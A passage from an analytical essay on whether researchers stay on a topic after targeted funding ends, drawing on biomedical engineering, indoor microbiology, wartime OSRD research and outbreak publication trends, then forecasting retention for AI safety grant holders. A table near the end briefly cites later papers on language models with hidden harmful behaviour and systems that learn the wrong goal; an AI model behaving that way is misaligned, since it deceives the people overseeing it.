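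Whitaker's funding doesn't account for all of this. Departments multiplied while the NIH budget was doubling and medical technology companies were hiring. A university willing to put up $18 million probably already had plans for the subject, so some departments might have opened without the foundation, only a few years later. Biomedical engineering is also a broad topic. A professor could drop the research on artificial joints that Whitaker had funded, switch to brain scanners, and still count as retained.

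### Indoor microbiology

Sloan later paid for research on a much narrower topic, the bacteria, fungi and viruses that live inside buildings. From the mid-2000s to the late 2010s, it spent about $50 million to get microbiologists to work with architects and building engineers. The program supported research centers such as one at the University of Oregon, fellowships for postdocs, and a website and network for researchers in the new field. Sloan also helped pay for a 2017 report on what the field should study next, written by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

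Papers on indoor microbes have continued to appear, but no other funder seems to have created a program of similar size. Researchers can apply to general funders, where they compete with everyone else in microbiology or engineering. Sloan moved on to funding research on the chemistry of indoor air. The new program was an obvious place to apply for building engineers who had joined the microbe program as newcomers, so Sloan may have drawn some of its own grant holders away from indoor microbes.

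Some of the expertise remained useful. In early 2020, researchers from the Oregon center and the network published advice on limiting the spread of Covid-19 inside buildings. They could do this quickly because they already knew how microbes and ventilation interact, though Sloan had not funded them to study pandemics.

The three programs left different things behind:

| Program | Money | Posts and departments | Training | Main source of later funding |
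|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral economics | Relatively modest | Jobs in existing economics departments | Summer institute and small grants for doctoral students | Russell Sage Foundation |
| Biomedical engineering | More than $710 million | New departments at 30 or more universities | More than 400 graduate fellowships | NIH and the universities |
| Indoor microbiology | About $50 million | A few university centers | Postdoctoral fellowships | General research funders |

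Of the three programs, the two that later gained a large new funder did best, but three cases are far too few to separate the effect of later funding from that of students or departments. Successful fields are also more likely to attract a large new funder. As with DARPA's programs, the published histories probably favor successes, and they can't be checked against a list of foundation programs comparable to NSF's list of centers, because none exists.

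### Whether new PhDs carry a topic on

All three foundations paid for training, hoping that young researchers would build careers on the new topic. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, tested an earlier step, whether more research money leads to more PhDs on a topic. They counted US dissertations from 1980 to 2020 on energy technologies such as solar, nuclear and coal, and compared the counts with Department of Energy research budgets.

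Money and dissertations could rise together simply because a technology looks promising. To account for this, Dugoua and colleagues used the difference between what the department requested for each technology and what Congress provided. A senator might add money to support a laboratory in his home state, a reason that has little to do with the technology's prospects. They removed the part of the difference predictable from factors such as the size of the request and which party was in power. The method assumes that Congress doesn't know better than the department which technologies are about to do well.

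They then estimated

log D(j, t) = α + β · log S(j, t) + controls + error

where D is the number of dissertations on technology j in year t. S is the money spent on that technology up to then, with older money counting for less. The preliminary estimates of β were about 0.2 to 0.4, so 10% more accumulated funding led to roughly 2% to 4% more dissertations. That works out at $3 million to $6 million for each extra dissertation, although the money also paid for other research.

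How quickly the supply of new PhDs would dry up after a program ended depends on how fast the effect of old money fades. Dugoua and colleagues tried several rates. Suppose a technology has had steady funding and produces 100 dissertations a year, β is 0.3, and all the funding stops:

| Years after the money stops | Dissertations if old money loses 50% of its weight each year | Dissertations if it loses 10% |
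|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 97 |
| 3 | 54 | 91 |
| 5 | 35 | 85 |

These figures are only an illustration, because the estimates come from budgets that were higher or lower than requested, not from programs that closed. Still, one can say little about the end of a program without knowing the rate. At the faster rate, the topic loses almost two thirds of its new PhDs in five years, while at the slower rate it hardly shrinks.

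At the faster rate of 50%, three quarters of the accumulated money comes from the current year and the one before. A PhD usually takes five years or more, so many of the extra dissertations would come from students who were already enrolled and chose an energy topic when their adviser got the money. Some may only have mentioned solar cells in the abstract, since the count relied on words in titles and abstracts. Students like these might easily drop the topic.

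Dugoua and colleagues found that technologies with a 1% larger stock of dissertations had about 0.6% more patents, after controlling for fixed differences between technologies and trends common to all of them. This is consistent with graduates continuing to work on the topic, but the patents could belong to other people responding to the same opportunities. The study did not follow the graduates into their later careers. Matching the names on the dissertations to later patents and papers would help show whether the graduates stayed with the topic.

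Many graduates would still be missing from the papers because they take the topic into companies. North Carolina State's ERC trained over 210 master's and doctoral students, and more than 180 of them went into industry. This was a success for NSF, which wanted to make American companies more competitive, but it could also hurt the center that trained them. Williams and Lewis mention that graduated ERCs had to cope with companies needing less university research because they had hired so many of the centers' own students.

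## Wartime and outbreak research after the emergency

After an emergency, the reason for the research often disappears along with the money, whereas the problem usually remains when a center or foundation program closes. In 2017 the drug company Sanofi dropped its Zika vaccine after cases had fallen and the US government had cut back its support. The government would probably have kept paying if cases had stayed high, so it is unclear how Sanofi would have reacted to a funding cut alone.

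The same problem affects counts of papers. Suppose that

Δ log P = b · Δ log M + c · Δ log I

where P is the number of papers on a topic, M is the money for it, I is researchers' interest and Δ is the change from one period to the next. If money, interest and papers all halve, then b + c = 1. But money could explain the whole decline (b = 1, c = 0) or none of it (b = 0, c = 1). Data from more outbreaks would not help if money and interest fell by the same proportion each time.

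Outbreak research can also stall because too few patients remain to study, a problem that more money or interest can't solve. A trial of the Ebola drug ZMapp aimed to enroll 200 patients but had only 72 when the West African epidemic faded.

### Wartime technology

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran much of America's civilian research for the Second World War and closed soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1945 it awarded more than 2,200 contracts to companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Their subjects included radar, electronics, rockets and early work on nuclear fission. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind almost one in eight US patents.

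To find out what this money left behind, Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, divided patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, and estimated

log P(i, c, t) = β(t) · log R(i, c) + α(i, c) + δ(t) + error

P is the number of patents in county i, technology c and year t, and R is OSRD's share. The other terms control for fixed differences between clusters and changes common to all clusters. β(t) measures how far clusters with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead in patenting by year t.

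Before 1940, clusters that would later get more OSRD money grew no faster than the others. They pulled ahead during the war, slipped back briefly when it ended, and then pulled ahead again until at least 1970, when the data end. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding. Gross and Sampat also associate a doubling of OSRD's share with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. They seem to read their coefficients directly as percentages. If so, the increases are closer to 15% and 23%, because doubling the share multiplies patents by 2 to the power of the coefficient.

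In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had its radar laboratory, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and then returned to their prewar level, but by 1965 they were more than ten times that level. An analyst who stopped measuring five years after the wartime funding ended, as is common in studies of grants, could have concluded that the funding's effect had vanished.

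OSRD's contractors produced little of the later growth. Most of it came from other companies, and from patents that did not cite OSRD's. Local companies expanded into the new technologies, others moved their research into the area, and new companies formed. Gross and Sampat found the same pattern among inventors from two of the largest wartime laboratories. The topics therefore survived mostly through other people's work, which a retention rate for the original researchers would not have shown.

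Cold War military spending doesn't seem to explain why OSRD's effect lasted. Government-funded patents did grow faster in the clusters that OSRD had supported, but this was entirely because of military research. Patents funded by civilian agencies showed no clear increase. Patents without any government funding grew about as much as the military ones, and OSRD's effect was similar whether a cluster had many or few government-funded patents after the war. These tests could still miss part of the military's influence, because a company that expected to sell radar sets to the Air Force might have paid for the research itself.

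The results overstate how much OSRD added to research as a whole, because clusters with little wartime funding declined after the war. Some research probably moved from them to the clusters with more funding. The effect also appeared only in counties that had been in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s. Still, US patents in the technologies with the most OSRD funding grew over 50% more than patents in the same technologies in Britain and France. That comparison is imperfect, since the war had damaged both countries' economies far more than the US economy.

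Above all, demand for electronics did not fall when the war ended. Consumers wanted televisions, companies wanted computers and the military wanted missiles. The OSRD results show that research on a topic can continue after the emergency agency that funded it closes, but they provide little evidence about what happens when demand also disappears.

### Penicillin and malaria

OSRD's medical research offers more contrast, because demand for some of its subjects did fall. OSRD's Committee on Medical Research spent about $400 million in 2024 dollars on roughly 570 contracts. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) counted the papers under each medical subject heading from 1930 to 1970 and compared subjects that had a wartime contract with subjects that did not.

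Wartime funding seems to have had its largest and most lasting effect on subjects with few papers before the war. Relative to unfunded subjects, their output remained 50% to 100% above its prewar level until at least 1970. Well-established subjects also grew quickly during the war, but then declined slowly and were back at their 1940 level by 1970.

The number of penicillin papers published each year rose from zero before the war to 450 at the peak, then settled at about 150. Papers on malaria drugs also rose sharply during the war, but the increase did not last. Every American hospital had patients who needed penicillin, whereas malaria was disappearing from the United States and a very effective drug, chloroquine, came into use just after the war. This suggests that remaining demand mattered more than the end of the emergency. But penicillin research also kept some of its support. NIH's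 parent agency took over about 40 open contracts, and the wartime penicillin panel became NIH's first review panel for outside grants.

The First World War provides a rough test of whether need alone increases research. Doctors faced urgent military problems then too, but the government did not direct funding to research on them. Gross and Sampat listed those problems from documents of the time and found little evidence that the war had increased research on them.

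The wars differed in more than funding, however. In 1917 the United States had a weaker drug industry and nothing like penicillin to develop. OSRD also did more than pay for research. For natural penicillin, it mainly persuaded companies to take part, passed information between them and organized clinical trials. The comparison therefore tests the whole program rather than the funding alone.

Gross and Sampat also checked whether later NIH grants explained the lasting growth, and their results did not change. They recorded only whether NIH had funded a subject between 1948 and 1970, so a subject with one grant counted the same as a subject with hundreds. Large differences in later funding could still explain some of the growth.

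Gross and Sampat warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against generalizing too much from the war. In 1940 the federal government funded very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Today's emergency programs add to a large existing system, so they may have less room to create new fields.

### Papers after SARS, Ebola and Zika

SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, spread in 2003, and there have been no known infections since 2004. *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports that papers on SARS peaked at 716 in 2004 and then declined for 15 years. The peak year depends on the search, because *Collaboration Network and Trends of Global Coronavirus Disease Research* puts the peak for coronavirus articles in 2005.

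The decline looks very different for SARS alone than for coronaviruses in general. The table shows yearly averages calculated from PubMed counts in Ohniwa, Kijima and colleagues (2021), *COVID-19 as a Research Dynamic Transformer*:

| Period | All coronavirus papers per year | Papers per year indexed under the SARS virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2002 | 170 | Fewer than 1 |
| 2003–2006 | 795 | 436 |
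| 2007–2012 | 514 | 154 |
| 2013–2016 | 857 | 75 |
| 2017–2019 | 850 | 38 |

Papers on the SARS virus fell by more than 90% between 2003–2006 and 2017–2019, but coronavirus research as a whole stayed above its pre-SARS level. In 2007–2012, almost entirely before the related disease MERS appeared, researchers published three times as many coronavirus papers a year as before SARS. PubMed also grew, so the share of its papers that were about coronaviruses rose by less. Some SARS researchers may have moved to other coronaviruses, but paper counts can't show whether they did.

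Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese research on SARS responded quickly and then declined steadily, while American researchers paid more sustained attention. The United States had hardly any SARS cases, so local need is unlikely to explain the difference. American virologists may have had steadier funding, partly because of the biodefense money that followed the anthrax attacks of 2001. If so, research fell less after the outbreak where more money remained. Testing this would require data on SARS funding by country and year. *Research Progress of Coronavirus Based on Bibliometric Analysis* reports that more than half of coronavirus studies from 2003 to 2020 had funding, but that figure doesn't show when the money rose or fell.

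In *Publications in PubMed on Ebola and the 2014 outbreak*, Ballabeni and Boggio (2015) counted more than 888 publications with "Ebola" in the title in 2014, about 13 times as many as in 2013. The increase began in August, as infections and news coverage surged. New grants take months to produce papers, so researchers must have produced most of the first wave with money and data they already had.

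Congress gave NIH emergency funding of $238 million for Ebola in December 2014 and $152 million for Zika in September 2016. While waiting for the Zika money, the White House moved about $500 million of unspent Ebola funds to Zika, although most of that was not for research. A new emergency can therefore take money from an earlier one, even if people are still worried about the first.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, Ebola papers peaked in 2016 and kept falling after a new outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease*, which used a different search, shows a different pattern:

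| Year | Ebola papers |
|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Fewer than 50 a year |
| 2016 | About 246 |
| 2020 | Almost 800 |
| 2022 | About 360 |
| 2023–2025 | Close to the 2022 level |

The review links the 2020 peak in Ebola papers to the Congo outbreak. Covid may also have contributed, because many papers that year compared it with earlier epidemics. The number of papers then fell by about 55% in two years, but it remained at least seven times as high as before 2014. Unlike SARS, Ebola keeps returning, which gives researchers and funders a reason to continue.

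The number of papers on Zika peaked in 2018, well over a year after the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. Many were probably late results from research that began during the outbreak. Zhang and colleagues' data end in 2019, too early to show the level at which Zika research settled.

Research on other viruses follows the same general pattern. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* compared SARS and MERS with seven other diseases and found that publications dropped most sharply after an epidemic ended. But funding often follows the same course. *Mapping the research landscape of antibody therapy for Ebola virus disease* reports that the West African epidemic brought unprecedented investment and a surge of research, followed by a decline after 2020. Publication counts alone therefore cannot show whether researchers published less because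 they lost their grants or because they lost interest.

### Who stayed in Covid research

Covid drew in far more people than any earlier outbreak. *One-Year In* (2022) found 73,000 Covid publications for 2020 in Scopus, a large publication database, or 2.8% of everything it listed for that year. In a January 2021 survey described in *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), about 34% of scientists said they had worked on a Covid-related topic in 2020. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021) counted 720,801 people who had written or co-written a Covid publication by August 2021. Half of them had published at least five full papers, so not all were students or one-time authors.

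The number of new Covid papers has fallen since the early 2020s, though it remains far above the 831 coronavirus papers that PubMed listed for 2019. This decline doesn't show what share of entrants stayed, because it could occur if most left or if most stayed and wrote fewer Covid papers each. The three author and publication counts above stop well before the World Health Organization ended the emergency in May 2023, so they measure only how many people entered the topic.

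Ohniwa and colleagues claim that most newcomers to coronavirus research were there temporarily. As evidence, they report that people who had published on coronaviruses between 2015 and 2019 appeared on only 0.9% of the 2020 coronavirus papers they examined. For influenza research, which had no similar surge, the figure was 24.6%.

These figures show how many newcomers arrived, not how many earlier researchers left. Suppose 100 coronavirus researchers write 100 papers a year both before and during an outbreak. If newcomers write another 9,900 a year during it, the original group's share drops to 1%, even though everyone stayed. Ohniwa and colleagues also matched people by name and affiliation, so a researcher who changed universities looked like a newcomer. Their data end in August 2020, too early to know whether the people who joined that year would leave.

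To measure retention usefully, researchers would need to identify everyone who first published on coronaviruses in 2020 or 2021 and check what they published from 2024 onwards. They would also have to separate people who changed topic from those who wrote about Covid's effect on their usual work. Many of the newcomers in Ohniwa and colleagues' data had published on subjects such as prostate disease and radiotherapy before 2020. It would be misleading to say that a urologist abandoned Covid research if she wrote one paper about postponed operations while continuing to work in urology.

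The citation penalty for changing topic gave researchers who really did switch one reason to go back. Others may have gone back because their Covid grant ended, or because they had joined only to help in a crisis. A retention rate could not distinguish these reasons without data on each person's funding.

### Separating lost money from lost interest

The clearest test would be a topic that lost its funding while people still cared about the problem. The program cuts that Babina and colleagues studied come fairly close, because interest in the subjects seems to have lasted while federal funding fell. The cuts harmed researchers who relied on those programs, which is good evidence that losing money matters even when interest remains. But Babina and colleagues measured output and careers, not whether researchers who kept publishing changed topic.

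Gun violence research is another possible case. In 1996 Congress redirected $2.6 million of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before. It also barred the agency from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control. Tens of thousands of Americans still died from gunshots every year, so the need for research remained. But the ban also made the topic politically risky, which could have driven researchers away even if they had found other money.

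Covid may allow a better test. In 2022 NIH awarded about $577 million to nine centers to develop drugs against viruses that could cause a pandemic. In March 2025 it told them it was ending the grants because the Covid pandemic was over, although the centers also worked on other dangerous viruses. An analyst could compare the centers' researchers with similar virologists whose grants continued. Both groups would have seen the same fall in public concern about Covid, so if the centers' researchers moved away from antiviral research more than the others did, that would suggest that losing the grants was a cause.

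## What the evidence predicts for AI safety funding calls

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by making sure they do what people intend. SARS research lost its funding and its urgency at about the same time, but interest in AI safety kept growing while several targeted funding programs ended. Almost nobody has tracked what happened to the people those programs funded, so a forecast has to rely mostly on evidence from medicine, energy and other fields.

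### Calls that have ended or lost their funder

| Call | Money | Grants | Ending | Follow-up of grant holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $6.5–7 million | 37 | Planned expiry around 2018 | One review after 18 months |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | About $20 million for AI by mid-2022 | 76 for AI | Donor collapsed in November 2022 | None known |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million | Not published | One-time call | None known |
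| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | $10.9 million | 11 | No proposals accepted after January 2024 | None known |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, funded its 2015 call with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and the 37 winners were to share about $7 million over up to three years, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. Most winners were computer scientists, but some were philosophers or economists.

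The only follow-up is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). After a year and a half, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, or about one per project, and 87 workshops that grant holders organized or attended. These figures cover output while the funding was still coming in, so they can't show which researchers stayed in the field after it ended.

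After only a brief look at the projects, Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that the call had caused all of this work. They thought eight grants had gone to people or organizations that were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. These recipients all belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and often worry about AI. The staff had also become more concerned about relabelling. But they counted nine promising projects that probably would not have happened without the call.

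The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. It opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. Some people who had already been paid were trying to return the money before they could be ordered to, according to a Reuters report cited by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023).

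Open Philanthropy invited applications from grant holders who had lost funding, including those working on AI risk. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers and made separate grants to organizations. It does not seem to have published what these people did next.

The collapse resembles a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research. An analyst could compare people whose money had arrived by November with people who were still waiting, but two things weaken that comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, which gave both groups a new reason to work on AI. Some people who had received their money also set it aside, so they may not have been much better off than those still waiting.

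OpenAI announced its *Superalignment Fast Grants* in late 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The program offered researchers and nonprofits $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000. OpenAI said applicants needed no experience in the field.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the number of grants. The total funding could cover at most 100 grants of the smallest size. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), fewer than 2% of applications succeeded, so if OpenAI made 50 grants, it must have received more than 2,500 applications. OpenAI asked grant holders for a short email every quarter and for public results at the end, so reporting stopped when a study of retention would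 need to begin.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for research on making systems that learn from data safe and resilient, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program. Cooper (2024) reports that 11 projects shared the $10.9 million that NSF announced, although later awards may have raised the total. NSF has archived the program, so researchers can no longer apply, but a three-year project that started in 2024 would still have money today. It is therefore too early to measure whether researchers stay with the topic after their funding ends.

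### A small check of the 2015 grant holders

FLI published the names of its grant holders, and some of their later work is easy to find. Of the 37 grants, 32 funded research projects and five funded a research center, meetings or training. The leaders of at least seven of the research projects published on AI safety in 2022 or later, more than three years after their grants were due to end.

| Grant holder | Subject of the 2015 project | Subject of a later paper |
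|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Learning what people want from their behavior | Managing extreme risks from AI (2024) |
| Paul Christiano | Systems that act as a human operator would have | Language models with hidden harmful behavior (2024) |
| Owain Evans | Learning preferences from imperfect choices | Harmful behavior in language models after narrow training (2025) |
| Katja Grace | Forecasting AI progress | Survey of AI researchers' forecasts (2024) |
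| Vincent Conitzer | Moral judgment in AI systems | Combining conflicting human feedback (2024) |
| Ramana Kumar | Agents that reason about changing themselves | Systems that learn the wrong goal (2022) |
| Long Ouyang | Software that infers what its user wants | Language models that follow instructions (2022) |

Seven out of 32 is 22%. This is a minimum, because the table lists only well-known people whose later work stands out. It shows nothing about the other 25. Most of the later papers also have many authors, and one paper doesn't show that someone spent much time on the topic.

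The table also can't show what the grants achieved. Christiano and Grace were already working on AI safety before the call. The roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants would make a useful comparison group, but their names do not seem to be public.

FLI's largest award, $1.5 million, went to a center for AI strategy led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He ran it from his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024 after a long conflict over hiring and fundraising with the university faculty it belonged to. By then its AI policy group had become an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Research on AI strategy has continued since the institute closed.

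### Switching costs in machine learning

Applying findings from other fields to an AI safety call requires three assumptions, each partly wrong: that its grant holders resemble the researchers in those studies, that money for the topic ends with the call, and that publications show who stays. Under these assumptions, most newcomers should return to their old subjects within a few years, as Myers's results at NIH suggest, and most researchers already working on safety should continue.

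Most of the earlier studies cover biomedicine, energy, physics or engineering, where a new topic can require a new laboratory. Machine learning researchers need little specialized equipment. Someone who builds programs that recognize objects in photographs can start studying why those programs fail, using the same computers and much of the same code. Fuxin Li's FLI project was about such failures.

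Computing power is expensive, and OpenAI set aside half of each student fellowship for computing and other research costs. But unlike a colony of laboratory monkeys, computing power works equally well for almost any topic in machine learning, so spending on it doesn't commit researchers to AI safety.

Researchers who can move to a topic easily can probably leave it easily too. Suppose a researcher values her old topic at 100 and safety research without a grant at 90. If the effort of going back takes only 2 off the value of her old topic, she leaves. But if another funder raises the value of safety research to 99, she stays, even though leaving would still be easy. Machine learning researchers should therefore react more strongly than biologists to the money and jobs available when their grant ends.

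Grant size also matters. Many FLI projects had three-year budgets averaging about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy noted that this was less than the expected cost of one graduate student. The NIH awards that Myers studied were several times larger. FLI's grants may have been enough to start a side project, but they were unlikely to make an established professor give up her main subject.

Many safety researchers joined the field because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may accept a lower salary or worse career prospects to stay in it. The studies of targeted grants did not measure this motive. It should matter most for researchers already in the field and people from the effective altruism movement, and least for professors who came for the money.

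The Swedish calls are probably the closest match, because several were about computing and their success rate was almost the same as that of FLI's call, about 12%. Losing applicants in the Swedish calls moved towards the topic about as much as winners did. FLI's call might have had a similar effect on its finalists, who had to write research plans of up to 15 pages. OpenAI told applicants to keep their main application short. Someone who writes a short application will probably read less and meet fewer collaborators than someone who spends weeks on a full proposal, so short applications may save time but weaken this effect.

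### Where money came from after a call

In 2015 it was reasonable to think that money for AI safety research would end with the Future of Life Institute's grant call. The institute wanted to fund research that would otherwise lack money, and it warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from NSF, DARPA or a company.

Other funding soon followed, some of it from the same sources. FLI made a second, smaller round of grants in 2018. It then chose eight PhD students and one postdoc for new fellowships, with five years of funding for the students (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). In a separate call, Open Philanthropy awarded $15.7 million for work on AI alignment, which means making AI act as people intend. One recipient was Michael Wellman, whose FLI project was on the risks of automated trading. NSF, which had seemed an unlikely source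 of money in 2015, started its own safety program in 2023.

The FLI call may have helped bring in some of this money. Open Philanthropy reports that Russell argued for including similar language in an earlier NSF call. It also suspected a connection with DARPA's explainable AI program but had no specific evidence. Both agencies might have become interested anyway as AI improved.

Funders are still active in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute has brought together £27 million for its Alignment Project and announced its first 60 grants. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its partners include Microsoft and OpenAI, which is contributing about £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. OpenAI wants outside researchers to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods fail.

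Larger sums may follow, but they are less certain. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. It had not said how quickly it would spend the money when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) appeared. In mid-2026 DARPA and NSF were also planning AI grants for universities, according to Granted AI, a website for grant seekers. These would provide $750,000 to $3 million for at most a year, so a team that relied on one would soon need another.

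A researcher may be less secure than this list suggests, because the funders are connected. Open Philanthropy helped pay for both the FLI and the NSF calls. It was also the obvious place for grant holders to turn when FTX collapsed, but the collapse left it with more requests. It expected to raise its standards for new grants, although it still planned to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades.

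Suppose each of two funders has a 20% chance of leaving the field within five years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both leave is 4%. If one leaving raises the chance that the other leaves to 50%, the chance that both leave is 10%. A second grant therefore protects a laboratory best when the money comes from a different source than the first grant's.

### Jobs at AI companies

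AI companies can keep people in safety research without giving them grants. Christiano worked at OpenAI for several years after his FLI award, and Ouyang was at OpenAI and Kumar at Google DeepMind when they wrote their papers in the table. Nobody seems to have counted how many former holders of safety grants work at AI companies, so these cases show that this happens but not how often.

A job at a company may be no more permanent than a grant. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team in 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, soon joined Anthropic, a rival company, to continue similar research. A less well-known researcher might have found this harder.

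The team's grants continued after the team ended. In November 2024, six months later, Oxford announced that it had received one for a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Grants already committed can protect outside researchers when a company changes its plans, but they don't guarantee renewal.

Companies can also draw researchers away from a funded topic. Manuela Veloso's FLI project was about robots that explain their decisions, and in 2018 she became head of AI research at JPMorgan Chase. Banks need AI systems that can explain their decisions too, so she may not have left the subject entirely. But an employer with many uses for a machine learning expert can easily assign a former safety researcher to something else.

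### What publications miss

Company jobs also make publications a less reliable sign of who stays. A safety researcher at a company may spend her time testing products or writing confidential reports. A publication database would miss this work and much of what small safety organizations produce. Grace's group, AI Impacts, publishes its results as articles on its website. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced a $49,310 grant from FLI to keep a part-time researcher, not to produce a set number of journal papers.

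The field's vocabulary has changed as well. FLI asked for "robust and beneficial" AI in 2015, and OpenAI asked for "superalignment" in 2023. The measured similarity between a grant holder's papers and the text of the 2015 call could therefore fall over time even if she stayed in the field.

Sometimes researchers should leave a topic. Kumar's project was about agents that prove mathematically that changing their own code is safe. The work may still turn out to be useful, but today's most capable systems are large neural networks, which don't work that way. Kumar then turned to systems that learn the wrong goal. A funder would probably be glad, because he left his grant's narrow topic but continued to work on its purpose.

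An analyst can deal with this by measuring retention at two levels. Suppose a call on logic-based agents funded 40 people. Four years after it ends, four still study such agents, 16 study the safety of language models and 20 have left safety research. Retention is 10% for the narrow topic and 50% for the field. Both rates are needed, because the first alone would make the call look like a failure and the second doesn't show how few people still work on the original topic.

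Growth in the field causes the opposite error. As safety becomes a normal part of machine learning, people who never received a targeted grant also start publishing on it. Relabelling becomes easier too, because more kinds of research count as safety. Matched controls would help account for the field's growth, but detecting relabelling would require reading the papers.

Publications are a more up-to-date measure of research activity in AI safety than in most fields, because machine learning researchers usually post their papers online within months of finishing the work. Unlike in energy research, most papers that appear three years after a grant has ended should therefore report work done after it ended.

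### A conditional forecast

This forecast is an inference from other fields and the facts above, not a research finding. The figures are the share of people with grants of about three years who will spend at least a fifth of their working time on AI safety four years after the money ends. Unpublished work at companies counts.

| Situation when the grant ends | Newcomers | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|
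| No successor money | 10–25% | 50–75% |
| Other funders present | 25–50% | 75–90% |
| Companies hiring | 30–60% | 75–90% |

The ranges are rough judgments, because none of the studies of targeted grants reports separate retention rates for newcomers and incumbents. Each range has about an even chance of containing the true figure. The probability is about 85% that incumbents will stay more often than newcomers, about 75% that newcomers will stay more often when other funders are present, and about 60% that company hiring will have the same effect.

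If no new funding follows, many newcomers will probably leave, because their old subject is closely related and easy to return to. Some will continue, since a professor with a salary and a few computers can keep a small safety project going at little cost. Most incumbents at universities will probably stay for the same reason. Those at small nonprofits are at greater risk of having to stop, because their organization may close.

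Having other funders to apply to should matter most for newcomers who have published enough to compete for a second grant. The Alzheimer's supplements would be a good test of this, but no follow-up is available. If one showed that supplement holders left Alzheimer's research despite plentiful funding, the range for newcomers in the second row would be too high.

Company hiring is harder to predict, because the same skills are valuable elsewhere in the company. It should also change what people work on. Companies have an obvious use for someone who can stop a language model from giving dangerous advice, but less use for a philosopher like Peter Asaro, whose FLI project was about who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. Machine learning researchers can therefore get many job offers while philosophers funded by the same call get none.

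Technical safety researchers can now turn to other funders or to companies that hire them, so the first row of the table is probably too pessimistic for most grant holders in the field. That could change quickly if AI companies cut costs or a major donor left.

Even if retention is high, the call may not have caused it. Suppose a call funds 40 newcomers. If no other funding follows, six stay in the field, and one of 40 matched controls enters it. If many other funders follow, 16 stay, but their money also draws in eight of the controls. Retention rises from 15% to 40%, but the number who are there because of the call rises only from five to eight.

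### Design choices for safety funders

Funders can decide how their own grants end, though they can't control whether companies will be hiring in four years. The best evidence is on the timing of renewals. Tham and colleagues found that late renewals led single-R01 laboratories to lose some of their junior staff. A safety funder could decide on renewals about a year before the money runs out. This should keep more people employed. It could plausibly keep them on the topic too, but that is less certain.

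Contracts should also last as long as the projects they fund. FLI paid for its multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants. After hearing from grant holders, Open Philanthropy concluded that single multi-year grants would make it easier to plan research and hire. It considered this a minor lesson, and nobody tested whether longer contracts would have kept more people in the field.

Some evidence also supports funding students. Dugoua and colleagues found that more energy funding led to more dissertations, but nobody has checked whether those graduates stayed in the field. The evidence that funding students brings people into a field is therefore stronger than the evidence that it keeps them there.

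A student post also has to last long enough. OpenAI's fellowship paid for one year, about a fifth of a typical American PhD, so the student needed other money for the rest. FLI's later fellowships covered five years. Longer fellowships should tie a student's training more closely to safety, but each costs more, so a funder can support fewer people.

Supporting unsuccessful applicants could plausibly help, but this is untested. If they still move towards the topic, as they did in the Swedish calls, the funder already has a list of researchers who are changing direction. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals for its first round and announced 60 grants, so about 41 shortlisted applicants were not among the first winners. Giving each of them £20,000 would cost £820,000, about 3% of the Alignment Project's total. The money would be wasted on those who had other funding or were already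 doing the research.

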